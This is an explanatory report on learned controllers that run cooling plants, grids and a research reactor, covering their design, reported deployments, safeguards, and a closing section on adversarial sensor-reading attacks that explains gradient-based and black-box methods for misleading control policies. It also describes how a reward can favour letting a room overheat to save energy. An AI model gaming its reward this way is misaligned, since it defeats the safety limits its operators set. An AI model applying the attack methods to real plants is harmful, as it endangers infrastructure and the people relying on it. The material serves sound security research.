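# Learned controllers in infrastructure operation: attacks, faults and safety assurance

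## How a learned controller runs a plant

A learned controller is software that operates physical equipment using a rule learned from data or simulation, rather than logic written by an engineer. It sets temperatures, flows, voltages or power output directly, without a person approving each action. Some data centers, commercial buildings, process plants and power grids run part of their equipment this way, often to save energy. The equipment is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. OT is much older than machine learning, and a learned controller is usually added to a plant that already has controllers. The damage it can do and the safeguards that can stop it depend largely on which of those older controllers it replaces.

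### One cooling loop

Large buildings are commonly cooled with chilled water. Pumps send the water to coils, where it absorbs heat from the indoor air that fans blow across them. A chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, moves that heat into a second water loop, which carries it to cooling towers outside. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that DeepMind and Google ran on two plants of this kind with Trane, a supplier of building management systems.

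Every control loop in such a plant has the same parts, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something, here the temperature of the water leaving the chiller. A controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. In the chiller, the actuator is the motor that drives the compressor. The water temperature changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats.

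The usual method for computing the command is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Writing $e(t)$ for the error, meaning the gap between setpoint and measurement, the output is

$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i \int_{0}^{t} e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Åström and Hägglund (2019) explain that the proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term accounts for past errors, and the derivative term anticipates future errors by extending the current trend in a straight line. The integral term removes a small, persistent error that the proportional term alone would leave. Engineers tune the three constants for each loop.

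Lund University's lecture slides *PID Control* list much that the formula omits, including actuator limits, switches between operating modes, and "windup". Windup occurs when a valve is fully open but the water is still too warm. The integral keeps growing, so the valve stays open too long after the water has cooled.

Nearly all plants use PID control. *PID Control* (2020), a textbook chapter, cites a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. A learned controller in a working plant therefore almost always sits above PID loops or replaces some of them.

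### The layers above the loop

A PID loop often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly executes a fixed control program written by engineers. Besides PID, a PLC handles timing, counting and conditions such as "do not start this machine unless that pump is running".

NIST describes a supervisory controller that collects data from the field controllers and sends them setpoints, with cycle times across the layers ranging from milliseconds to minutes. In a building, the supervisor is the building management system. According to Luo and colleagues, most chiller plants follow a "sequence of operations", a set of hand-written rules for when to switch equipment on or off and what setpoints to use. Good rules are hard to write because the equipment interacts. Lowering the setpoint for the water from the cooling towers makes the tower fans work harder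 and the chillers less hard, and the best balance changes with the weather, the load and the number of machines running.

Engineers often describe these layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from the equipment upwards. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with eight other agencies. The right-hand column applies the model to the cooling plant.

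| Level | What it contains | In the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometers, valves, pumps, fans |
| 1 | Local controllers, including PLCs | The loop that holds the water temperature |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, operator screens | The building management system |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, stores of past data | Logs of readings and commands |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Energy reports, maintenance budgets |

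CISA places machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Most of its examples are advisory, such as spotting anomalies or predicting when a machine needs repair, whereas a learned controller's output changes the plant. A learned controller may also be hard to assign to a level, because it can do the work of level 2 while running in a cloud service and sending commands into the plant from outside.

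### Setpoints or actuators

A learned controller can replace the supervisor and write setpoints for PID loops. Every five minutes, Luo and colleagues' controller sent the building management system twelve values, including water temperatures and flow rates. The management system ran its own safety checks and could change the values before passing them to the equipment. The PID loops continued to hold whatever setpoints they received.

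Alternatively, a learned controller can drive the actuators directly. The 2018 paper *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* reports on a controller that set fan speeds and water flow inside the air handling units of a data center's server floors. Previously, according to the University of Waterloo lecture slides *Data center cooling using model predictive control*, a local PID controller on each unit regulated air pressure and temperature independently of its neighbours. Independent loops can produce a poor result for the whole floor, and a single controller that takes all the units into account can do better. But if that controller opens a valve too far, there is no PID loop underneath to detect the temperature error and close the valve again.

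Writing setpoints is milder than switching equipment directly, but the difference can be smaller than the word "setpoint" suggests. In the chiller plant, five of the twelve values were the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps that should run, and setting those is closer to switching equipment than to adjusting a target. CISA advises caution with any AI system that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators know of them.

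### Reinforcement learning

One way to obtain a learned controller is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it by trial to maximise a reward. At each step $t$ the controller receives the state $s_t$ of the plant, takes an action $a_t$ and earns a reward $r_t$. The function that maps states to actions is the policy, $\pi$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

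Here $T$ is how far ahead the sum runs, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Sensors never measure everything happening in a real plant, so strictly the controller receives an observation, not the full state. Luo and colleagues use "observation" and "state" interchangeably. They selected 50 of 176 measurements for the observation, and their reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in five minutes.

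That reward doesn't account for comfort or safety, so on its own it would favour switching the plant off. The team therefore added 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations. Software can guarantee a limit on an action, such as a maximum setpoint, with simple arithmetic, but whether a limit on an observation holds, such as a maximum water temperature over the next quarter of an hour, depends on what the plant will do.

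Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run. For the other settings, the software generated about 100,000 candidate actions within the action limits, and ten neural networks predicted the energy use and critical sensor readings that would follow from each. The software discarded candidates whose predicted readings, plus a margin for disagreement among the networks, broke a limit. It normally chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. About one time in twenty, it tried a promising but less certain action to gather data. Unlike the action limits, the observation limits depended on the predictions being right, so bad predictions would have let a bad action through the filter.

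Training data can come from a simulator, a plant's records or live operation. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018), Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues used EnergyPlus, a building simulator, to train a data center's cooling controller, and had to design only the reward. Luo and colleagues had no sufficiently accurate simulator and began with less than a year of records from the old rule-based controller. That controller had kept many of its settings the same throughout, so the networks learned to predict energy use while ignoring the actions. Their ordinary prediction error still looked good, and the team found the flaw only by testing how predictions changed when an action changed. The team eventually trained on the learned controller's own operating data alone, although there was about a tenth as much of it. Live operation added only around 300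 samples a day, and the team retrained the networks daily on everything collected so far.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) reaches its decisions by another route. It keeps an explicit model $f$ of the plant and solves a planning problem afresh at every step:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(\hat{s}_k, a_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{s}_{k+1} = f(\hat{s}_k, a_k) \ \text{ and limits on } \hat{s}_k, a_k$$

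Starting from the current measurement $\hat{s}_0$, the controller searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost $c$ over a horizon of $H$ steps, using the model to predict each following state. It applies only the first action, takes a new measurement and plans again. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) used a one-hour horizon and a five-minute control interval in its experiments, so each plan had twelve steps. Constant replanning lets MPC work with an imperfect model, since each new measurement corrects the last prediction. A PID loop does not plan ahead. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) uses one as its baseline and describes it as purely feedback-based and non-predictive.

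MPC does not have to involve learning. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites chiller plants where MPC uses physics-based models and forecasts of load and weather. MPC becomes a learned controller when its plant model comes from data. For example, the controller in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* began with little or no prior knowledge, varied fans and valves at random within safe bounds, and fitted a linear model to the results. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) says that the constraints, the cost function and the model of outside disturbances can also come from data, and describes a variant that predicts directly from recorded inputs and outputs, without a model.

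The line between MPC and RL is blurred. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a review, counts the same data-center MPC among its RL examples, and the chiller policy above, which uses predictions and a filter, looks much like a planner. Where the limits take effect matters more for safety. MPC has the advantage of including them in the optimisation at every step, but a temperature limit still applies to the predicted temperature rather than the actual one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a tutorial, lists stability and constraint satisfaction among the guarantees available for data-driven predictive control, alongside conditions on the data and error bounds that depend on how noisy it is. If the real error exceeds the bound, the proof no longer applies to the plant.

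### Three kinds of bad outcome

The mildest result of a wrong action is a loss of efficiency, where the plant still does its job but costs more to run. Conventional control often accepts this loss on purpose. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* describes fixed settings that over-cool a data center to avoid hot spots. Part of a learned controller's savings may come from reducing this extra cooling, which also served as a buffer against mistakes.

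A loss of service is worse, such as when a server hall gets too warm and the computers shut down, or a production line halts. Damage and injury are a separate kind of consequence. NIST lists both among the possible results of unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, and of interference with the systems that protect equipment and people. Many plants have independent safety systems to guard against damage and injury.

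Evidence about one outcome is of little use for judging the others. An experiment in which false readings raise a simulated building's energy use by a tenth does not show that anyone could destroy a chiller. Similarly, a protection that prevents explosions may do nothing to limit electricity costs.

### Faults and attacks

Much can go wrong without an attack. Luo and colleagues found missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one number, and measurements in different units from the limits that applied to them in the plants' data. Sensors drifted out of calibration. Chillers lost performance over months and years as dirt and scale built up, then recovered at once after cleaning. The software that passed the controller's commands to the equipment changed several times during the trial.

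Changes like these lead to model drift, which CISA defines as a loss of accuracy over time when a model meets data that its training data did not represent. An altered production process can be enough to cause it. Rare conditions also reduce accuracy, but without any gradual change. A controller whose training data includes no heat wave has to extrapolate when one arrives.

A learned controller can also compensate for a faulty sensor until the sensor is fixed. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the sensor used for the temperature limit, and the controller correctly raised the chiller's setpoint by 2°F. If a technician then recalibrated the thermometer, this correction would become an error, and with 300 new samples a day the networks might take some time to adjust.

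An attack can produce the same symptoms as a fault, but unlike a fault, an attacker can choose the timing and the error that do the most harm. A good record against ordinary sensor failures is therefore weak evidence that a controller can resist deliberate ones. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, models and deployment software to cause wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures. This gives an attacker four positions from which to target a learned controller.

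| Position | What the attacker changes | A fault that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Sensor readings, forecasts, equipment status | A drifting or stuck sensor |
| Training | Recorded data, the simulator, the reward | Records with wrong units or too little variety |
| Model and settings | The stored policy or plant model, the cost, the limits | A limit that someone entered wrongly |
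| Outputs | Setpoints or commands on their way to the plant | A lost or delayed message |

If a controller retrains on live data, an attacker who can falsify its readings can also influence the model trained on them. Daily retraining is the natural remedy for drift, but it leaves the controller exposed to this attack.

The attacker's positions also differ in how much the learned part of the controller matters. An attacker who controls the outputs doesn't need it, because false setpoints would work equally well against a plant with hand-written rules. In the other three positions, the attacker works through the controller, which keeps running normally and issues the harmful command itself. That command still has to pass any checks between the controller and the equipment, such as those in the building management system. An attacker at the outputs may already be past these checks.

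## Where learned controllers operate today and what they have achieved

The best-documented learned controllers run cooling systems, mostly in data centers. Cooling takes about 30–40% of a typical data center's energy (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), so even a modest improvement saves money. Learned controllers are still uncommon elsewhere. According to *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PID and model predictive control still dominate practical applications, and reinforcement learning is only starting to bring real-world improvements. Nearly all the published results come from the companies or research teams that built the controllers.

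### Google's data centers

Google's first learned system for data center cooling made recommendations, and the data center's managers decided whether to follow each one (*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, MIT Technology Review, 2018). *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on the records of thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the energy a building uses to the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

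The team tested the system at a live data center by switching its recommendations on and off. Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in PUE overhead, which is the energy used by anything other than the computers. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the PUE to 1.17. They described the cooling saving both as "up to 40 percent" and as a consistent 40%, published a graph of one typical day, and did not state how long the test lasted.

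In 2018, Google removed the approval step at the request of operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new arrangement. Every five minutes, cloud software reads the state of the cooling system, predicts the effects of many combinations of actions, and picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits. It sends these actions to the data center, where the local control system checks them and carries them out.

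Google gave the controller eight safety mechanisms, some of which act before a command leaves the cloud. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the low-confidence ones. It also checks the chosen action against limits the operators wrote. The local control system then checks the command again, against its own limits.

The other mechanisms deal with failure. The system continuously checks for broken limits, and the cloud and the site stay in constant communication. If the learned controller breaks a limit, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes in the equipment. The older hand-written rules remain available as a backup. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and their commands override the software's.

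The confidence estimate comes from the learned controller itself, so a badly trained controller could be both wrong and confident. The local check doesn't depend on that estimate, which makes it more useful against a faulty model. Gamble and Gao describe how Google designed the protection but don't report how often any of the eight mechanisms intervened, so we can't tell from their account how well it worked.

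When autonomous control began, the sites reportedly used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had before AI control. Nine months later, the reported saving was about 30%. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to the larger training set, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same period. Because the comparison is with past performance, it can't fully separate the controller's effect from other changes at the sites.

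The autonomous version was not necessarily worse than the 2016 version, despite its lower figure, because the two announcements used different measures and Google had confined the autonomous controller to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings for more safety. Google planned to widen that range as the technology matured. A good record inside the narrow range would be only partial evidence of how the controller would perform in the wider one.

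The controller also found strategies that its operators hadn't expected, such as using winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the building. Such surprises complicate supervision, because an operator who is used to unexpected actions turning out well may be slower to override a wrong one.

### Two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues applied a similar algorithm to two chiller plants outside data centers. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Cooling demand in such buildings rises and falls with the number of people inside, whereas demand in a Google data center is fairly stable.

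In a stronger test, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The team discarded the first two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's actions would not affect the other's results. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers beforehand, so the savings against an average plant might be larger.

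The learned controller's advantage shrank in hot weather and at high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running near its maximum leaves the controller fewer choices. A wrong action could also be hardest to correct under these conditions.

The team also made it routine to test how a new model's predictions respond to a changed action. For instance, a model should predict that running two chillers at low load uses more energy than running one. The team came to decide whether to deploy a model mainly by its combined score on these tests.

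The learned controller broke some of its limits on sensor readings, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Part of the problem was the limits themselves. Building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to write down every limit mathematically. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action. In other cases, the team found that the rule-based controller was taking actions that the learned one was forbidden to take, and relaxed the limits. Because the team was correcting the limits during the trial, the number of violations is hard to interpret.

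The building management system could switch between its own rules and the learned controller's values. It sometimes took control back from the learned controller, and the team discovered some data faults only because of this. The switch was also used in daily changeovers, but a planned handover in normal conditions is easier than one when the plant is already close to a limit.

### Learning away from the live plant

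Luo and colleagues' controller kept learning while it ran the plant. Two other data-center projects did their training beforehand.

Meta trained a policy for controlling a data center in a physics-based simulator. The simulator represents the building's geometry, materials, equipment and control strategies, and predicts temperatures and energy use. Training starts from conditions that Meta's sensors recorded. The software tries different actions and updates the policy using those with the best reward. The simulator can also supply conditions that the data center has not yet experienced, which Meta expects to make the controller more reliable in unusual events.

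In 2021, Meta let the policy control one setpoint, the supply-fan airflow, in a pilot region. The temperature and humidity limits stayed fixed. Meta reports that over the next couple of years the policy cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and that temperatures never went outside the specification. Meta has begun extending the method to its other existing data centers. It does not say how often the policy changes the setpoint or what takes over if the policy fails.

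A small reduction in airflow may save a large share of fan energy. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, as Zhan and colleagues point out, so slowing a fan by about 7% cuts its power use by 20%.

Zhan and colleagues, working with the data center company Global Data Solutions, chose not to use a simulator, arguing that an accurate one for a server room is very hard to build and that policies trained in simulation rarely work in a real data center. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, although its task was much simpler. Zhan and colleagues' controller sets the fan speed and valve opening of every air-cooling unit in a room, so 11 units require 22 outputs. It uses about 80 values, which the system collects every two to five minutes.

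Their method, offline RL, learns from a fixed set of past records without experimenting on the plant. Like Luo and colleagues' early data, these records come from conventional controllers and cover a narrow range. The algorithm can therefore overestimate how well untried actions would work, and these errors build up as training continues. A common remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded behavior, but this tends to make the policy too cautious to improve on the old controller.

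Zhan and colleagues supplement the records with knowledge of physics. Their model of the room links each cooling unit to the sensors near it and must satisfy time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the underlying laws of physics stay the same if time runs backwards. During training, the algorithm favors actions consistent with both the recorded data and this symmetry.

The reward combines energy use with temperature:

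$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_{m} f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_{n}\ln\!\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right) - \beta_3\sum_{m} o_m - \beta_4\sum_{m}\ln\!\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)$$

Here $f_m$ is the fan speed of unit $m$ and $o_m$ is its valve opening. $T_n$ is the air temperature at sensor $n$ in the cold aisles, from which the servers draw their air, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$. The thresholds are $\rho_T$ and $\rho_L$, the weights $\beta_1$ to $\beta_4$ set the importance of each part, and $r_0$ is a constant that keeps the reward positive.

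The logarithmic terms turn the temperature limits into gradual penalties. The term for one sensor is less than 0.01 at five degrees below the threshold, about 0.7 at the threshold, and about 5 at five degrees above it. The reward therefore discourages crossing the threshold but does not prohibit it. If the weight on temperature were too low, a policy could get a higher reward by saving energy and letting the room get too warm.

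Zhan and colleagues report cooling energy savings of 14–21% and no violations of safety or operating limits in 2,000 hours of experiments in a large commercial data center. The experiments varied in length and add up to about 83 days, which is enough to reveal frequent failures but not rare ones. Because violations are unacceptable in a commercial data center, the team compared its method with others in a separate test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit.

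### Liquid cooling for AI clusters

Computers that train large AI models create a harder cooling problem. Thousands of processors, many of them liquid-cooled, can go from idle to full power within seconds. A PID controller reacts only once the coolant has warmed, which takes three to five minutes according to Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for industrial plants. Meanwhile, the processors may slow down to avoid overheating. Operators often prevent this by keeping the coolant colder than necessary.

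Phaidra's RL controller reads the electrical power of the server racks, which rises before the coolant warms, and sends new setpoints to the units that distribute the coolant. Phaidra says this shortens the effective response time from minutes to less than ten seconds. The company tested the controller against well-tuned PID control on working systems, including a cluster training language models and equipment belonging to CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. During sudden increases in load, the temperature overshoot was 75–80% smaller than with PID control. The two companies are now extending the controller to the rest of CoreWeave's liquid-cooled systems.

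These figures come from a press release and describe temperature stability, not energy savings. With smaller temperature spikes, operators can then save energy by running the coolant warmer, which gives the chillers less work. But the plant would then depend more on the controller. If the controller failed during a sudden rise in load, the warmer coolant would leave less time before the processors had to slow down. Phaidra does not describe the limits on the setpoints or how a site returns to PID control.

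### Chemical plants, grids and reactors

In one of the few well-known cases outside cooling, Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR announced in 2022 that an RL controller had run a distillation column in Japan for 35 days. Distillation columns separate liquids by their boiling points. According to the companies, existing automatic control could not handle this part of the process, so experienced operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. The plant adopted the controller for regular use the following year. This is more demanding than cooling an office, since a poor decision can spoil a product as well as waste energy, but again the companies reported the results themselves.

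Electricity grids appear to be at an earlier stage. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up the studies required before new connections, and support operators in real time. Supporting operators is closer to Google's 2016 arrangement than to its 2018 one. Closed-loop results are much harder to find for voltage control or dispatch (deciding how much power each generator produces) than for cooling. Success in simulation or in an advisory role would not fill that gap, because the software's output does not directly change a real grid in either case.

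A test on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, comes closer to closed-loop use, but the role of the learned part is unclear. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) that a team had adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically. Computers in Idaho, a cloud service in Virginia and the reactor worked together in real time. The system calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod, and nobody at the site had to move a control rod by hand. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, described a test of this kind in September as the first in the United States.

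The team began with an automatic control loop, so the first remote adjustments were not learned control. It then made the loop "further autonomous" with an RL model. Idaho National Laboratory says this model was running in software that simulates the reactor's physics, whereas Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model itself as simulating the physics. Neither account makes clear whether the learned policy chose the real rod's movements or mainly acted on the simulated reactor. The test is therefore evidence of remote automatic control with an RL component, but not yet of a learned policy running a reactor.

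The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout the experiment and could overrule any request from the remote system. The experiment depended on this separation, which let the team test an unproven controller without relying on it for safety.

### Comparing the results

The percentages do not form a ranking, because they measure different things.

| Controller | What it sets | What it learned from | Reported gain |
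|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 (Evans and Gao) | Nothing directly; it advises managers | Past sensor data | 40% less cooling energy |
| Google, 2018 (Gamble and Gao) | Cooling equipment, every 5 minutes | Data center operating data | 12%, later about 30%, less energy per unit of cooling |
| Luo and colleagues | 12 chiller-plant values, every 5 minutes | Live operation, after a start on past records | 9% and 13% less plant energy |
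| Meta | Supply airflow | Simulator and past data | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fan speeds and valve openings | Past records only | 14–21% less cooling energy |
| Phaidra | Coolant-unit setpoints | Not stated | 75–80% less temperature overshoot |

Fans account for only part of a cooling system's energy use, and cooling for only part of a data center's. If cooling takes 30–40% of the total, cutting cooling energy by 14–21% lowers the site's consumption by about 4–8%. Luo and colleagues' comparison, which has the smallest percentages, is probably the most convincing because they alternated the controllers and adjusted for weather and load.

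### What the trials left untested

The results come from plants in ordinary operation. The two commercial trials each lasted three months, in a season between cooler and warmer weather, so they provide little evidence of how the controllers would perform in a prolonged heat wave or when several machines fail at once. They also provide little evidence of how safely a plant can leave learned control. Google lists a neutral state, backup rules and human override for this purpose, but has published no test that deliberately fed the learned controller bad data or made it issue a dangerous command.

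The largest gap in these results is that none of the reported savings, running hours or violation counts measures how the controllers respond to attacks. Testing this would require falsifying sensor readings, tampering with training data or altering the controller's settings, then recording how far the plant departed from normal operation and which safeguard stopped the departure.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the software model that exchanges data with the Purdue reactor. The model's developers warn that its data and recommendations may be vulnerable to malicious interference, and they call for authentication, integrity protection and security monitoring. They present their results as groundwork for evaluating cybersecurity and autonomous control.

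## Small changes to sensor readings that mislead a control policy

Researchers have run many tests on simulated power grids and buildings using deliberately false readings. In a typical experiment, an attacker makes small changes to the readings a policy receives. The attacker changes nothing else directly, including the plant's true state and the controller's software, so any harm comes from the actions the policy takes in response to the false readings.

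In its general form, the attacker's problem is to choose the errors $\delta_t$ that make the policy's total reward as low as possible:

$$\min_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_T}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T} r\big(s_t,\pi(s_t+\delta_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=f\big(s_t,\pi(s_t+\delta_t)\big),\quad |\delta_{t,i}|\le\epsilon_i$$

The policy acts on the altered readings $s_t+\delta_t$, while the plant $f$ evolves from its true state $s_t$. The bound $\epsilon_i$ limits the error in reading $i$, usually to make it hard to notice. Many studies first scale every reading so that its normal range runs from 0 to 1, in which case a bound of 0.05 allows an error of up to 5% of that range.

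### Why chosen errors do more than noise

Take an invented policy that switches a server room between high and low cooling. It reads the air temperature $T$ in °C and the computers' power draw $P$ in kW, and picks high cooling when this score is positive:

$$0.8\,(T-24)+0.02\,(P-400)$$

At 24.3 °C and 400 kW the score is 0.24, so the policy picks high cooling. If an attacker lowers the readings by 0.2 °C and 5 kW, the score becomes −0.02 and the policy picks low cooling. The other three combinations of errors of the same size leave the choice unchanged. Raising both readings gives 0.50, raising the temperature and lowering the power gives 0.30, and lowering the temperature and raising the power gives 0.18.

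The attack works because both errors lower the score, one by 0.16 and the other by 0.10. Random errors often cancel out, and the gap between the effects of chosen and random errors grows with the number of readings. Luo and colleagues' chiller controller, for example, used 50 measurements. If an error in each measurement could shift a score by the same amount, chosen errors would shift it by 50 times that amount, while errors with random signs would typically shift it by about seven times that amount (the square root of 50).

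### How an attacker finds the worst errors

The invented policy has only two weights. A neural network has far more, but for small changes in its inputs it usually behaves much like a weighted sum. The weights in that sum are the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each reading. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate the gradient exactly. The fast gradient sign method then shifts every reading by the full bound in the direction that does the most harm. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger method, takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any reading that exceeds its bound.

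Without a copy, an attacker can estimate the gradient by trying out inputs. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, raised and lowered one reading at a time by a small amount $h$ and compared the results:

$$\hat g_i \approx \frac{L(s+h\,e_i)-L(s-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $L$ measures the attacker's goal, such as the distance between the normal action and the misled one, and $e_i$ singles out reading $i$. Only the sign of each estimate matters, so rough estimates are enough.

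A third option is to train a second network to imitate the policy from records of the policy's observations and actions, then calculate the gradient on the second network. Changes to sensor readings that mislead one network often mislead another that does the same task.

### What the control loop does with a wrong action

A single wrong action may do little harm, since the next true reading reflects its effect. In the server room, low cooling lets the air warm up. If the power draw stays at 400 kW, the true score passes 0.26 once the air reaches about 24.3 °C, and errors of 0.2 °C and 5 kW can no longer make the computed score negative. An attacker who falsifies the readings indefinitely can therefore raise the switching temperature by at most about a third of a degree.

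A wrong action is more likely to cause trouble in other plants. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, false readings led a controller to charge a battery during peak load, which overloaded a power line for more than eight hours of a 24-hour test. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such errors as compounding over time, because each wrong action changes the situation in which the policy acts next. An attacker may not have to falsify every reading. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) recounts that researchers misled policies in 2017 by altering observations at only a few steps.

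### Early experiments on grids and buildings

Chen and colleagues tested controllers that set the output of generators and storage in a simulated grid with 39 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. The reward was a penalty for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits, so values closer to zero are better. The table gives averages over 200 test samples, with errors of up to 5%. PPO and A2C are two common RL algorithms.

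| Controller | No attack | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL policy (PPO) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| RL policy (A2C) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |

Deliberately chosen errors harmed both RL policies far more than random errors did, although individual results varied widely and the PPO policy even performed better with random errors than with none. MPC was much more robust, but it used an approximate physical model of the grid, so the comparison provides little evidence about MPC with a model learned from data.

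In *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked a simulated policy for demand response, in which customers shift or reduce their electricity use to help the grid. They searched for errors with particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of trial solutions without using gradients, and could identify the most vulnerable data points.

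Emergency load shedding disconnects some customers after a fault so that the grid's voltage can recover before the problem spreads. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022) added small errors to the sensor readings of a load-shedding policy. They first tried conventional attacks, which did not aim for any particular wrong action. These lowered the policy's reward, but the voltage was below the recovery standard only 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% without an attack. When they instead chose errors to make the policy shed no load, the figure rose to between 27% and 39%, although the errors were no larger on average.

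In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) also found that changing a policy's actions does not always do much harm. Their policy charged and discharged one building's battery in CityLearn, a simulator that uses recorded building and weather data. Without an attack, the policy cut the building's electricity consumption by 12%. Attacks that changed about 99% of its actions reduced this saving only to 7–9%, because a slightly different rate of charging makes little difference. An attack that aimed for the worst possible action at every step more than tripled consumption, but it was obvious because it altered temperature readings by several degrees each time.

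The team's own method, which lies between the two, sorts the actions into charging and discharging and looks for errors that move the policy from one group to the other. Errors small enough to pass a statistical comparison with the true readings raised consumption by nearly 10%. For a single building, this is a loss of efficiency. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that causing a blackout would require attacking many such buildings, or one very large consumer such as an industrial park.

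### How much access the attackers had

The experiments let attackers alter readings on their way to the policy, but differed widely in what else they allowed. To test a defence against a strong attack, Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, assumed that the attacker had a full copy of the policy. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had much less access. It had recordings of safe runs and a similar environment to practise in, but couldn't try out inputs on the controller.

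| Study | Task | What the attacker knew or had |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Grid control | The observations, and the policy's answers to trial inputs |
| Wan, Zeng and Sun | Emergency load shedding | A full copy of one policy, which also served to attack two others |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues | One building's battery | A full copy, or in a separate test only past observations and actions |
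| Chung and Zhang | Grid voltage control | A full copy, but only voltage readings to alter |
| Fan and colleagues | Simulated vehicles and drones, one real robot | Recordings of safe runs |

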